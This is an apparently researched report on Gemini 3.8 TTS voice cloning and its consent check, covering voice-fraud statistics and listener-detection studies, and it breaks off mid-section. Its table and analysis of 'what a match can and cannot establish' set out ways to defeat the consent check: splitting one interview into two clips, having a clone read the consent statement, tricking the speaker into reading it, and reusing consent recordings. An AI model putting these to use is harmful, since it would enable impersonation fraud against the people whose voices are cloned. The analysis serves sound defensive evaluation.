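# Voice cloning in Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and its consent verification safeguards

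## What Google released and how voice cloning works

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns text into speech. Screen readers, satnavs and telephone menus have used it for decades, usually with a small set of voices chosen by the manufacturer. Voice cloning, a newer form of TTS, uses a recording of a real person to make a synthetic voice that sounds like them. Google added cloning to Gemini, its family of AI models, in September 2026, and calls it voice replication. A developer supplies about 30 seconds of someone's speech, called the reference audio, and a consent recording in which that person agrees to the cloning. Google's system then creates a voice that can read new text aloud.

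Someone can use a cloned voice to impersonate its owner to people who trust that person, so Google has added several safeguards. It checks that both recordings come from the same speaker, limits how long a cloned voice lasts, blocks cloning in some places and marks the resulting audio as AI-generated. Google has described some of these safeguards in detail but disclosed very little about others.

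### The September 2026 release

Google announced two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS, on 23 September 2026 in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026). Google's release notes for developers date the release to 22 September and list both models as generally available, meaning that the company regards them as finished products and no longer as previews.

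Developers can use the models through the Gemini API, which lets their own programs send requests to Google, or through Google AI Studio, a web interface to the same models. People who use neither will hear the new speech in other Google products. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* that Google was also bringing Flash TTS to Gemini Notebook and Flash-Lite TTS to its video tool, Google Vids. Voice cloning is done in AI Studio or through the API.

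Producing the speech costs very little. The programmer Simon Willison built a small web page for trying out the models on the day of the announcement. In *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground*, Willison (2026) recorded that Flash TTS, the more expensive of the two models, took about 20 seconds to generate 78 seconds of dialogue and cost 2.74 cents, or roughly two cents per minute of speech.

Google aims Flash TTS at creative work such as games, audiobooks and podcasts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*. Flash-Lite TTS is the cheaper model, for dubbing and voice agents (programs that hold spoken conversations). Flash TTS supports over 130 languages and Flash-Lite TTS over 100. The gap in quality looks small. Google DeepMind's product page for the models, *Speech generation*, lists scores of 0.920 for Flash TTS, 0.914 for Flash-Lite TTS and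 0.783 for the previous Gemini model on an index of reliability and expressiveness from the voice company Hume AI. In blind listening tests in English, Flash-Lite TTS scored 1087 points and Flash TTS 1061. None of these figures measures how closely a cloned voice resembles its owner's.

That previous model was Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, which Meshram and Gubin (2026) announced on 15 April in *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*. Its selling point was finer control over delivery. Users could tell the model how to speak but, as with the Gemini 2.5 TTS models, had to choose one of Google's preset voices. Google had been working on voice cloning for a while, though. The Decoder's *Google appears to be preparing voice cloning for Gemini 3 Flash* reported early on that AI Studio had a hidden option labelled "Create Your Voice", which opened a window for recording or uploading audio but did not yet work.

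Both new models, Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS, appear to support voice cloning, though sources disagree. Constantin and Keverenge credit the feature to Flash TTS, while Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, lists voice replication as supported by both new models but not by the 3.1 and 2.5 models. The guide also recommends Flash-Lite TTS for "reliable voice replication", so the listing is unlikely to be a mistake. It is the better authority because developers write their programs to it and would soon notice if a listed function failed. The API's design also suggests that cloning isn't limited to one model, since a developer creates a voice in one request, then names it in a separate request to whichever speech model will use it.

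The guide describes a library of "hundreds" of ready-made voices, but the press reported more than 2,000 and Willison's page loaded 2,089.

### How a short sample becomes a voice

Google has not published the architecture of its TTS models. Other companies have described theirs, which are similar to one another in principle. *MiniMax-Speech* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage system from the Chinese company MiniMax that clones a voice from a short recording.

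**Encoding the sample.** A digital recording is a list of measurements of a sound wave. At 24,000 measurements a second, the default output rate of Gemini's TTS models, 30 seconds of speech comes to 720,000 numbers. Most of them reflect the particular words spoken, which don't help in generating different ones. A neural network called a speaker encoder therefore reduces the recording to a speaker embedding, a short, fixed-length list of numbers that represents how the person sounds.

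An earlier Google system, described by Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, used embeddings of 256 numbers. The encoder develops its own scheme for these numbers as it is trained to tell thousands of speakers apart, so nobody sets one aside for pitch or hoarseness. After training, two recordings of one person produce embeddings that are close together even if the words differ, and usually closer than the embeddings of two different people.

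Jia and colleagues first trained their encoder for speaker verification, which automatically tests whether two recordings come from the same person, and then used it in speech synthesis. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the encoder together with the speech generator, so that the encoder would keep whatever helps to reproduce a voice. Their encoder also doesn't need a transcript of the sample.

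**Generating speech under that condition.** The generator in MiniMax-Speech works rather like a language model, except that it predicts sound where a language model predicts text. It writes out a sequence of audio tokens, each a code for a brief slice of sound. If $x$ is the text, $e$ the speaker embedding and $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ the audio tokens, the model computes

$$p_\theta(a_1, \ldots, a_T \mid x, e) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(a_t \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, x, e).$$

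The model generates each slice of sound based on the previous slices, the text $x$ and the speaker embedding $e$. Engineers call this conditioning the generator on $x$ and $e$. Replacing the embedding with another person's while keeping the text produces the same sentence in that person's voice.

**Turning tokens into sound.** The tokens are too coarse to play. A further network fills in the fine detail and produces the finished waveform.

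The symbol $\theta$ in the formula stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Cloning a new voice changes only $e$. Older methods adjusted the weights for each new speaker, which required more recordings and another training run. The newer method needs only a short sample because the model has already learned from many speakers how voices vary, and the sample only has to show where the new voice falls among them. The model estimates whatever the sample lacks. Half a minute of calm reading contains no shouting and probably no laughter, so a cloned voice's laugh is based in large part on how other people laugh.

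*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a second way to supply the sample. Microsoft's VALL-E system converts a three-second recording into audio tokens and puts them at the start of the sequence. The model then continues the sequence, and the most natural continuation is more speech in the same voice. Zhang and colleagues' system can use such a sample as well as the embedding, and they found that this made the result sound more like the speaker.

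It is unknown which method Gemini uses, or whether it combines them. In its advice to developers, Google describes the models as "trained to anchor on the audio reference first" and warns that written instructions to keep the voice steady make it drift more. This is the closest thing to a hint, and it would fit a speaker embedding, an opening stretch of audio tokens, or both.

Developers control the performance separately from the voice. They can ask for a line in an urgent whisper or out of breath, and can put a sigh, a sob or a cough at an exact point in the text. The guide includes cloned voices among the valid choices for such requests and lists no narrower range of emotion for them. But it limits two-person dialogue in a single request to preset voices, so a developer who wants two cloned voices in conversation must generate each turn separately and join the pieces.

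When cloning required a training run for each voice, a provider had hours of recordings to inspect and a slow, costly job to approve. The newer method takes little more than processing a file, so the provider has to check whose voice it is and whether that person agreed when it receives the sample.

### Speaker embeddings and voiceprints

A voiceprint is a measured representation of a voice that can identify a person. The term comes from law and security, while engineers use "speaker embedding" for a kind of data that is often the same thing. A speaker embedding is a voiceprint if it is precise enough to distinguish one person from many others. Anyone with the right software can also compute a voiceprint from a recording, although the recording itself is not one.

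Several laws regulate voiceprints as biometric data, like fingerprints, partly because people cannot change their voice after a leak as they would a password. Cloning services may hold similar data even if they do not try to identify anyone, because an embedding that captures a voice well enough to reproduce it can probably also be used to recognise it. Embeddings for cloning and verification can still differ, since a generator needs details such as speaking rhythm that a verification system may do better to ignore, but customers may not realise how sensitive both kinds are.

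### Voices made from a description

Google released voice design alongside cloning. The developer writes a description, and the system generates a custom voice to match it. Constantin reported that Google's examples include a high-energy DJ from Melbourne and a Japanese dragon. A remixing feature, which will adjust a voice's timbre, pitch, pace and accent, is due later.

Voice design and voice cloning can share most of their machinery. Zhang and colleagues created voices from text descriptions by generating the speaker features that cloning would extract from a recording, and left the main speech model unchanged. Google has not said how its own version works. Google DeepMind lists voice design as exclusive to Flash TTS, but Google's developer guide lists it for both models. The guide is again probably more reliable, though this is less certain than before because both sources are Google's.

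A cloned voice belongs to a real person, who has to consent to its use. Google doesn't ask for a recording when a voice is designed from a description, because that voice belongs to nobody. A detailed enough description could produce something close to a well-known voice, but 30 seconds of audio works better for imitating a particular person.

### What cloning is for, and the path from sample to speech

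Google DeepMind names dubbing, narration and "scaling voice talent" as uses. Dubbing can keep an actor's voice in a language the actor does not speak. An audiobook narrator can correct a misread line without going back to the studio, or license their voice for books they would never have time to record. Cloning matters most to people who are losing their speech, for instance to motor neurone disease, because it lets them keep speaking through a device in a voice their family knows. They have to make the recordings while they can still speak, because Google's process requires a spoken statement of consent.

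Suppose a publisher wants to use a narrator's voice. The narrator records about 30 seconds of ordinary speech and, separately, the consent recording. The publisher's developer uploads both in AI Studio or sends them through the API. Google's software compares the speakers in the two recordings and creates the voice only if they match. Google then either stores the voice and returns a voice ID, or gives the developer a client key to keep. The developer includes the ID or key with each text request, and Google returns speech in the narrator's voice. The audio carries SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark, and C2PA content credentials, which are signed metadata about where the audio came from.

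## Impersonation and fraud with cloned voices

Google's consent check is meant to stop people from cloning a voice without its owner's agreement. An attacker can often find a recording of the person they want to imitate, but is much less likely to have one in which that person agrees to the cloning.

A cloned voice is much more useful to criminals in some scams than in others. A caller posing as the victim's grandson succeeds only if the victim thinks they recognise him, but a caller posing as a police officer doesn't need to be recognised, because the victim has probably never heard the officer speak.

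### How attackers use cloned voices

In a family-emergency scam, the caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative who has supposedly crashed a car or been jailed and needs money immediately. The caller needs the victim's phone number, the relative's name and a sample of the relative's voice. A researcher interviewed on the podcast Across Acoustics said that three to ten seconds of audio is enough, so one social media video might be sufficient. The cloned voice makes the story believable before the victim has time to question it.

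A cloned text-to-speech voice is less suited to a long conversation, because someone has to supply every line. A caller who had to type each reply and wait for the audio would leave suspicious gaps. Scammers can avoid these gaps by playing a few prepared sentences before an accomplice posing as a lawyer takes over the call.

Fraudulent payment orders target employees who can move a company's money. The attacker has to know who those employees are, whose instructions they follow and how the company makes payments. A sample of an executive's voice is easier to get, since many executives give interviews and speak at conferences. Employees check a caller's identity without thinking when they recognize the voice, and a clone can pass that check. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) illustrates this with the line "I recognized my boss's voice on the phone, so I followed the instructions".

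Losses can be very large. *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime*, an article by Hope McVean for CREST, a British centre for security research, cites a 2021 Forbes report that fraudsters had cloned a company director's voice in a $35 million theft. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) cites a 2024 CNN report about a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Those attackers also faked a face, so the voice alone does not explain the loss.

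People who impersonate officials usually rely on authority and fear. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of software that warns people during scam calls, simulated a common scam in which the caller poses as a prosecutor and falsely accuses the victim of involvement in a crime. Few people know any prosecutor's voice, so cloning one would add little. Cloning matters more when the target knows the official. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) links to a May 2025 warning about a campaign in which criminals impersonated senior US officials with text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials, who might well have met the person being impersonated.

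Some banks let customers prove their identity by speaking, so a clone has to get past software rather than a person. To break into an account this way, a thief needs a recording of the customer and probably some account details. McVean writes that clones can fool these systems. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* describes a similar weakness in forensic laboratories, where automatic speaker identification performs substantially worse on cloned voices. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, argue that a bank's system would probably accept some clones that human listeners would take for somebody else.

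Someone fabricating a statement by a public figure needs only a recording, not a live conversation. Speeches and interviews provide hours of audio to clone, and the audience already knows the voice. Barrington and colleagues describe a case from January 2024, when an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the audio with a cloning service that cost as little as $5 a month. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million and the company that transmitted the calls $1 million. Prosecutors also charged Kramer with two dozen crimes, including voter suppression, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

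Fraudsters also use cloned voices to fake endorsements. The FBI describes fraudulent investment clubs that advertise with AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. Cloned voices can also be used to fabricate statements that damage the speaker's reputation, and McVean points out that ordinary people may have more to lose from this than famous people. A shop assistant fired over a fake racist remark, for example, loses their only income.

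### Reported losses

Neither of the two main sets of US fraud figures has a category for cloned voices. The closest is a label that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) attaches to complaints containing information related to AI. IC3 received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It applied the label to 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | All losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share of losses |
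|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Technical and customer support fraud | 47,794 | 574 | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| All complaints to IC3 | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

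The FBI uses the term "business email compromise" for fraud in which criminals pose as a company's executives or business partners to redirect payments. Most fake orders from an executive fall into this category, including those given by phone. The FBI classifies family-emergency calls as confidence and romance fraud.

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the $893 million in AI-linked losses. According to the FBI, criminals running these schemes often use AI to hold thousands of different written conversations at once. Complaints about the schemes also cover fake videos, but the share that involved a cloned voice is unknown. AARP, an American organisation for older people, mentions family-emergency calls first when it explains the total, but the FBI puts losses to those calls at just over $5 million and gives no count of how many callers used a cloned voice.

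The label can miss cases that involved AI and include cases that did not. Victims who never suspect AI do not mention it, and the FBI says that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI was involved. Others may blame a clone when the caller was a skilled human mimic on a poor phone line. The figures also can't show whether the problem is growing, because the FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024.

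The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) classifies fraud by the story the criminal told and the method of contact. Consumers reported losing about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, a record and about 25% more than in 2024. Of this, $3.5 billion went to imposter scams, in which the criminal pretends to be a person or organisation the victim trusts. Losses to imposter scams have nearly tripled since 2020, and these scams made up almost a third of all fraud reports, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*.

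Agostino (2026) noted in *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* that most people who reported an imposter scam had lost nothing. The others lost $1 billion to people posing as businesses, often banks, and $920 million to people posing as government officials. Some of these scammers may have used AI voices, but few would have had a reason to clone a particular person's voice.

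Adding the FBI's and the FTC's totals together would probably count some fraud twice, because the FTC's database takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies. Both totals also leave out fraud that victims never report. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* quoted the FTC's view that reported losses are just a fraction of the real ones. Because both agencies are American, their figures are of little use for estimating fraud in other countries.

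### Whether listeners can recognise a clone

Researchers have asked listeners whether a cloned voice sounds human and whether it sounds like a particular person. The second question matters more for impersonation.

Barrington and colleagues tested both, using short recordings of 220 American speakers and clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. In the test of identity, 304 people judged whether the same person was speaking in pairs of clips. The researchers did not tell them that some clips were AI-generated. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs when both clips were genuine and came from one person, 83% when one clip was a clone, and 11% when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. The clones were convincing but not perfect, since 59% of listeners answered "same" for every genuine pair from one person, while only 27% did so for every pair that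 contained a clone.

Another 300 people listened to single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for sentences read aloud and 77% for spontaneous answers. Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who doubt a caller should keep the conversation going and ask open-ended questions.

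Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found clones even harder to detect. Fifty British listeners heard 40 human voices and clones of the same 40 people, also made with ElevenLabs, from about four minutes of speech each. They judged 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones to be human. A standard measure of how well listeners separate the two is

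$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of human voices that listeners call human, $F$ is the share of AI voices that they call human, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal distribution. A listener who hears no difference scores 0, however often they answer "human". Here the overall shares give $0.305 - 0.202 \approx 0.10$, and the average of the listeners' individual scores was also 0.10, too low to distinguish from chance.

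When Lavan and colleagues repeated the test with 50 new listeners, the shares were 72% for human voices and 70% for clones. The average $d'$ of 0.13 was just high enough to rule out chance. But the researchers had removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings, which may have taken away useful clues.

Listeners do somewhat better with a little preparation. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played the same clones to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who first heard four labelled examples of each kind. As a group, they performed better than chance, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not help the listeners tell real voices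 from fake.

Tang and Groh ran a much larger identity test in 2026, with 1,290 listeners judging the voices of 100 American public figures. The clones were made with Cartesia Sonic 3, a newer commercial system. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59% of responses. These clones seem much less convincing than those in Barrington and colleagues' study, where the figure was 83%, but listeners also did worse with real recordings. They matched two real recordings of one person in only 69% of responses, and wrongly matched recordings of two different people in 26%.

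The choice of recordings probably explains much of the gap. Barrington and colleagues' speakers answered a series of prompts through the same web application, while Tang and Groh used recordings from different interviews and podcasts, where a person's voice varies more. In both experiments the clone scored below the real person, by 17 points in the first and 10 in the second. Some of Tang and Groh's clones convinced every listener and others convinced none, so an attacker who can generate several versions can pick the best.

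Most of these listeners did not know the speakers. In Tang and Groh's experiment, 78% of the judgments came from trials in which the listener failed to identify the public figure. A parent knows their child's voice far better, and *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* suggests that this familiarity makes some difference. Researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. The 47 participants found clones of themselves and their friends less trustworthy than the real recordings, or about as trustworthy, while 47 strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy.

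McVean's preliminary findings suggest the opposite. Her 120 participants detected about 73% of AI-generated clips of Linus Sebastian, who has a limited fan base, but only 63% of those of Donald Trump. Some judged the voice by their opinion of the speaker. One listener decided a clip was genuine because the person in it sounded like an "idiot". But knowing a politician from television is very different from knowing a daughter, and McVean plans to study friends and family next.

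It is also unclear whether older people are easier to fool. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a large study in which they were, but Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age in either of their tests.

Only one of these experiments used scam scripts. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 16 short openings of fraudulent calls to 22 people, half read by humans and half by AI voices (*Can You Tell It's AI?*, 2026). Listeners correctly identified the voice as human or AI 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The figure is not very precise because there were so few listeners and only two human readers. The humans also read from a script with every "uh" and "um" written in, which may have made them sound artificial. The AI voices were ready-made, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would mistake a clone for a person they knew.

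All of these tests probably overstate how alert listeners would be on the phone, because a researcher had asked the participants to concentrate on the voice. Someone who has just heard that their son is in hospital is thinking about him rather than the voice.

### Whether cloning drives fraud

Cloning has made impersonation cheap. One magician made the Biden call for $150, using a voice-cloning subscription. This doesn't show that cloning explains the rise in reported fraud, or even that scams with cloned voices succeed more often.

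The evidence that AI helps criminals steal more is mixed. The 135 complaints of business email compromise that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $224,000, against $123,000 for all complaints of that type. But companies probably investigate their biggest losses most thoroughly, which makes them more likely to discover AI in those cases. Other frauds don't show the same pattern. For government impersonation the averages were almost the same, at $27,000 and $25,000, and for confidence and romance fraud the complaints that mentioned AI had the lower average, $30,000 against $40,000. These figures don't distinguish fraud that used a cloned voice from fraud that used an email written by a chatbot.

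AI could also let criminals make more calls. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, an experimental system that combines a language model, synthetic speech and a telephone connection. In controlled experiments, it got a substantial share of participants to reveal sensitive information. This threat is serious, but it depends on automating the conversation and would work with any natural-sounding voice.

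Much fraud succeeds without voice cloning. Complaints that did not mention AI accounted for 99% of losses to business email compromise and to government impersonation. Even if the true share of AI is several times higher, most of the money went to criminals who used older methods. Many of them don't start with a call. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), which compares 2025 with 2020, identifies social media as a favourite way to reach victims. Some of the costliest imposter scams begin with a fake security alert that appears to come from a bank. Earlier research cited by Bhatti and colleagues found that people who take a scam call often go along with it despite having doubts, so the caller may not need a perfect voice.

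A direct test would compare how many people agree to pay when the same call is made in a relative's cloned voice and in a stranger's. None of the experiments above attempted this, and it would be hard to do ethically. Without such a test, the best guide to cloning's effect is what each fraud requires. Cloning probably makes the biggest difference to family-emergency calls, false orders from a known executive and fabricated statements by public figures, because all three depend on a voice the listener recognises. It may be essential to defeating voice login. These are the crimes a consent check can make harder, although criminals may switch to tools without one.

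Someone posing as a bank's security department does not need a voice the victim knows. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners rated ready-made AI voices as slightly more trustworthy than human ones, even though they more often recognised the AI voices as artificial. Google's consent check does not apply to Gemini's ready-made voices.

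## How Google asks for and checks the speaker's consent

Google's consent check tests whether the reference audio and the consent recording come from the same speaker. It can't determine whether the speaker understood what they were agreeing to, or whether the developer has a legal right to use the voice. Google relies on its contract terms and its policy on prohibited uses to address those issues.

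### From two recordings to a voice

Google's advice for an earlier cloning service, Instant Custom Voice, gives an idea of what makes good reference audio. The Chinese edition of Google Cloud's guide to that service, *Chirp 3:即時 Custom Voice*, recommends natural pauses and as little background noise as possible. The service's model copied the sound of the microphone, so a muffled sample produced a muffled voice. Google also advised people to speak with more energy than they wanted the finished voice to have.

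Sound quality probably matters for Gemini too. In October 2026, a user on Google's developer forum asked the company to build noise removal into its custom voices.

Constantin reported that the consent recording must come from the owner of the voice, so a signed form would not be enough. Google's main guide to speech generation mentions this "consent audio" but gives no script for it. It also does not list accepted languages, file formats or minimum lengths for either recording.

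A developer who doesn't use AI Studio sends both recordings in a POST request to `/v1beta/voices`, with `type` set to `"replicated"`. Developers can use the same address to create voices from written descriptions by setting `type` to `"prompted"`.

Each request also includes the developer's API key, a secret code that identifies their project to Google. The key should help Google trace a cloned voice to the project that created it if someone complains.

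If the speakers don't match, Google refuses to create the voice. The guide lists no error messages for a refusal, so it doesn't help a developer work out whether the software detected two different people or had trouble with a noisy file.

Google checks consent only at this point. In the guide's examples, later requests for speech contain the text, delivery instructions and the voice's name, but nothing about consent. The speaker does not approve each script and may never hear the results.

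### The consent statement in Google's earlier service

Instant Custom Voice is part of Chirp 3, a family of speech models that Google offers to businesses through Google Cloud. It uses the same basic procedure as Gemini, and Google has published the exact words the speaker must say.

The developer sends a reference recording and a consent recording, each as close to ten seconds as possible, to a function called `generateVoiceCloningKey`. Google returns a voice cloning key, a string of text that represents the voice. The developer keeps this key and can use it on several devices at once. Google doesn't limit the total number of keys but lets each project create only ten a minute, which would hardly slow down someone who wanted to clone a few people's voices.

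The Japanese edition of Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* guide lists the consent statement in each supported language, including Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and English. In English, the speaker says "I am the owner of this voice" and consents to Google using it "to create a synthetic voice model". Developers must use the statement for their chosen language and cannot write their own.

A fixed statement makes it even harder for an attacker to find a usable consent recording of the target. It also lets software transcribe the recording and compare it with the expected words, which would be much harder if people could consent in their own words.

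The consent recording can be reused because the sentence doesn't specify a date or project. Anyone who gets the file could submit it again with another sample of the same voice. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes a system that prevents this by generating a new sentence for every session.

The statement is also vague about what the speaker is agreeing to. It names Google but not the developer, who will decide what the voice says. Microsoft requires speakers to acknowledge that its customer will create and use the voice. Google's statement also sets no limits on subject, language or time. A Chirp 3 voice made from American English can speak German, French, Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, so the cloned voice of someone who consents in English may speak languages that person does not understand.

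Google may have kept the same consent statement for Gemini, since both services need two recordings and can give the developer a key to keep. But Gemini asks for a reference sample about three times as long, and Google may have changed the statement too.

Google's software libraries for Gemini contain another design, in which the developer apparently supplied a voice sample where they would now supply a voice ID. Google's *Class ReplicatedVoiceConfig* documents the Java library's settings for "the replicated voice to use". These settings have fields for the sample and its file format, but none for a consent recording.

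This doesn't prove that Google ever let outside developers clone voices without consent. A library can include settings for features that few customers can use, and Google could have collected consent separately. The newer design has an advantage, though, because developers must create a voice before using it. Google can therefore check consent once, in one place, and refuse to issue an ID or key if the check fails.

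### What a match can and cannot establish

Even if Google's software always judged correctly whether two recordings come from the same person, it would still accept some voices it should refuse, as these examples show.

| Reference audio | Consent recording | Result of comparing the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A narrator's sample | The narrator reads the statement | Match, as intended |
| A clip of the target | The attacker reads the statement | No match, so Google refuses |
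| A clip of the target | Another clip of the target, talking about something else | Match, so Google would also have to check the words |
| A clip of the target | A clone of the target, made with another tool, reads the statement | Possible match, so Google would also have to detect synthetic speech |
| A sample of the target | The target reads the statement after being tricked | Match, and no test of the audio would reveal the trick |

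The words in the consent recording must be checked as well as the voice. Otherwise, an attacker could cut one interview in half and submit the first part as the reference audio and the second as the consent recording, and the speakers would match. Google has said that it compares the speakers, but its speech guide does not mention checking the words. Google probably does check them, because it required an exact script for Chirp 3 and speech recognition makes the check easy.

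An attacker who uses a voice clone to read the consent statement is harder to stop, because the words would be correct and the voice might be close enough to pass. But that attacker already has a working clone from a tool with weaker safeguards, and would gain something only if Gemini's version were more convincing or cheaper to use.

The comparison also doesn't identify the speaker. Google's software can match two recordings of a senator without determining whose voice it is. To block the voices of politicians or celebrities, Google would have to compare each new sample with a separate list of their voices.

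A genuine consent recording is weak evidence of what the speaker intended. A scammer could call someone, pretend to be from their bank and ask them to read the sentence aloud "for security". An employer could ask staff to record the statement for a phone menu, then use their voices in advertisements, which may give the staff a claim for breach of contract. Google's software would have no grounds to reject either recording, because the right person spoke the required words.

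In its announcement, as quoted by Willison, Google invites people to clone "your voice or a voice you have the rights to use". This is broader than the feature's early name in AI Studio, which The Decoder reported as "Create Your Voice". It allows a company to clone an employee's or actor's voice, but Google has to trust the company's claim that it has the rights. Two matching recordings do not show who owns the copyright in the sample, or whether the speaker has already promised someone else exclusive use of their voice.

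Contract terms and usage policies can cover both intention and rights. Unlike a technical check, they can be enforced only after Google learns of a violation, usually because somebody has heard the audio and complained. They may deter a publisher with a reputation and a long-term account, but they are much less likely to deter a fraudster who needs the voice for one afternoon and may have opened the account with a stolen card.

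Google DeepMind calls the whole process a "secure, consent-based workflow". Its product page gives no test results for the consent check, such as how often it accepts the wrong speaker or rejects the right one. Those results might be in the model cards the page links to, which describe each model's abilities, limits and safety testing.

### Hard cases

Someone can give genuine consent and still fail Google's check, or pass it without having given meaningful consent.

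A hired actor can make both recordings in a few minutes, so the check is easy to pass. Agreeing on what the client may do with the voice afterwards is harder. Google's guide lists screams, moans and sobs among the sounds developers can request, which an actor who agreed to narrate a safety manual might not expect. A careful contract would specify terms that Google's procedure doesn't record: the kinds of text, the languages, how long the client can use the voice and whether they can share it with other companies.

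The check gives actors some protection against old contracts. Suppose an actor signed away the right to make synthetic copies of their voice ten years ago, before cloning worked well, and now objects. The company may have the contract and hours of recordings, but it still needs the actor to record the consent statement, and the actor can refuse whatever the contract allows.

To clone a young child's voice, the child has to record the consent statement, because Google's procedure needs a recording of the person being cloned and a parent's voice would not match. In most legal systems, however, a parent or guardian has to consent on the child's behalf. A family making an audiobook could have the child read the statement and the parent sign a written agreement, but the same recording would pass if a classmate had persuaded the child to make it as a joke. Google's speech guide gives no separate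 procedure for children, such as a second recording from a parent.

Relatives or an estate may have the right to license a dead person's voice, and may have good reasons to, such as finishing a documentary the person had begun to narrate. They can supply reference audio but not a new consent recording. An heir can't record the consent statement instead, because the heir's voice would not match the reference audio.

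The spoken consent statement also protects dead people's voices from use by strangers, at least if Google checks the words. Someone could try to assemble the statement from old interviews, but Chirp 3's sentence includes the word "Google", which would be difficult to find in recordings of anyone who died before the company was founded in 1998.

Requiring a spoken statement does the most harm to people who can no longer speak. A woman who has lost her speech to motor neurone disease may have years of family videos that would make excellent reference audio. Nobody has a better right to her voice, and she can consent in writing or with an eye-tracking device, but she can't record the statement. Google's guide describes no alternative, such as a staff review of her case.

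People who can still speak a little may have trouble too, because illness can change a voice so much that a new consent recording no longer matches a sample from before the diagnosis. If they recorded both the sample and the consent now, the two would match, but the clone would reproduce the damaged speech. The safest course is to make both recordings soon after the diagnosis, though that is a lot to ask of someone who has just received the news.

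Google could make an exception for a patient and keep the check for everyone else. For example, a doctor or speech therapist could confirm the patient's identity and wishes, and Google could limit the voice to a communication device. Each case would take staff time, but there would be far fewer of them than ordinary requests.

Someone asked on Google's developer forum whether developers may use a licensed synthetic voice as reference audio, and the question had two replies by 19 October 2026. A company that has used one supplier's voice for years might want to do this to keep the voice after moving to Gemini.

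The company could generate the consent statement in the synthetic voice, and the two recordings might well match even though no person had consented. If the supplier based the voice on a real actor, the actor's agreement may not allow another company to copy it. If the supplier invented the voice, there is no speaker to ask, and only the supplier's permission matters.

Google can't easily accept synthetic consent recordings from licensed companies while blocking attackers. A company with a valid licence and a criminal who has cloned someone's voice would both submit synthetic speech reading the consent statement. The recording wouldn't show who has a licence, so Google would have to examine the licence itself or refuse both.

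Speakers may regret agreeing to a clone, perhaps because they have left the company that made it or dislike what it has been used to say. Google's guide explains how developers create and list voices, but gives no procedure for the speaker to withdraw consent. The speaker may not have a Google account, and probably doesn't know the voice ID. In practice, they would have to ask the developer to stop using the voice, and complain to Google if the developer refused.

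Cloned voices eventually expire, but this doesn't guarantee that a speaker's withdrawal of consent will last. A developer who has kept both recordings could submit them again to create a new voice, unless Google requires a new statement each time or keeps a record of the withdrawal. Deleting the voice also doesn't remove speech the developer has already generated. Someone could use that speech as the sample for a clone in another service, without the speaker's consent.

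## How reliably software can match two recordings to one speaker

Google's consent check depends on speaker verification. The software may accept an impostor, who then gets a clone of somebody else's voice, or refuse someone who is cloning their own. Google's developer guide gives no method, threshold or error rate for the comparison, and Google does not appear to have published the method or error rates elsewhere.

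Researchers have tested many other speaker verification systems. The best rarely make mistakes with clear recordings of ordinary speech, but they do much worse in harder conditions and often accept cloned speech as the real speaker's.

### Comparing two voices

The software first computes a speaker embedding for each recording. It then measures how similar the two embeddings are, usually with a formula called cosine similarity:

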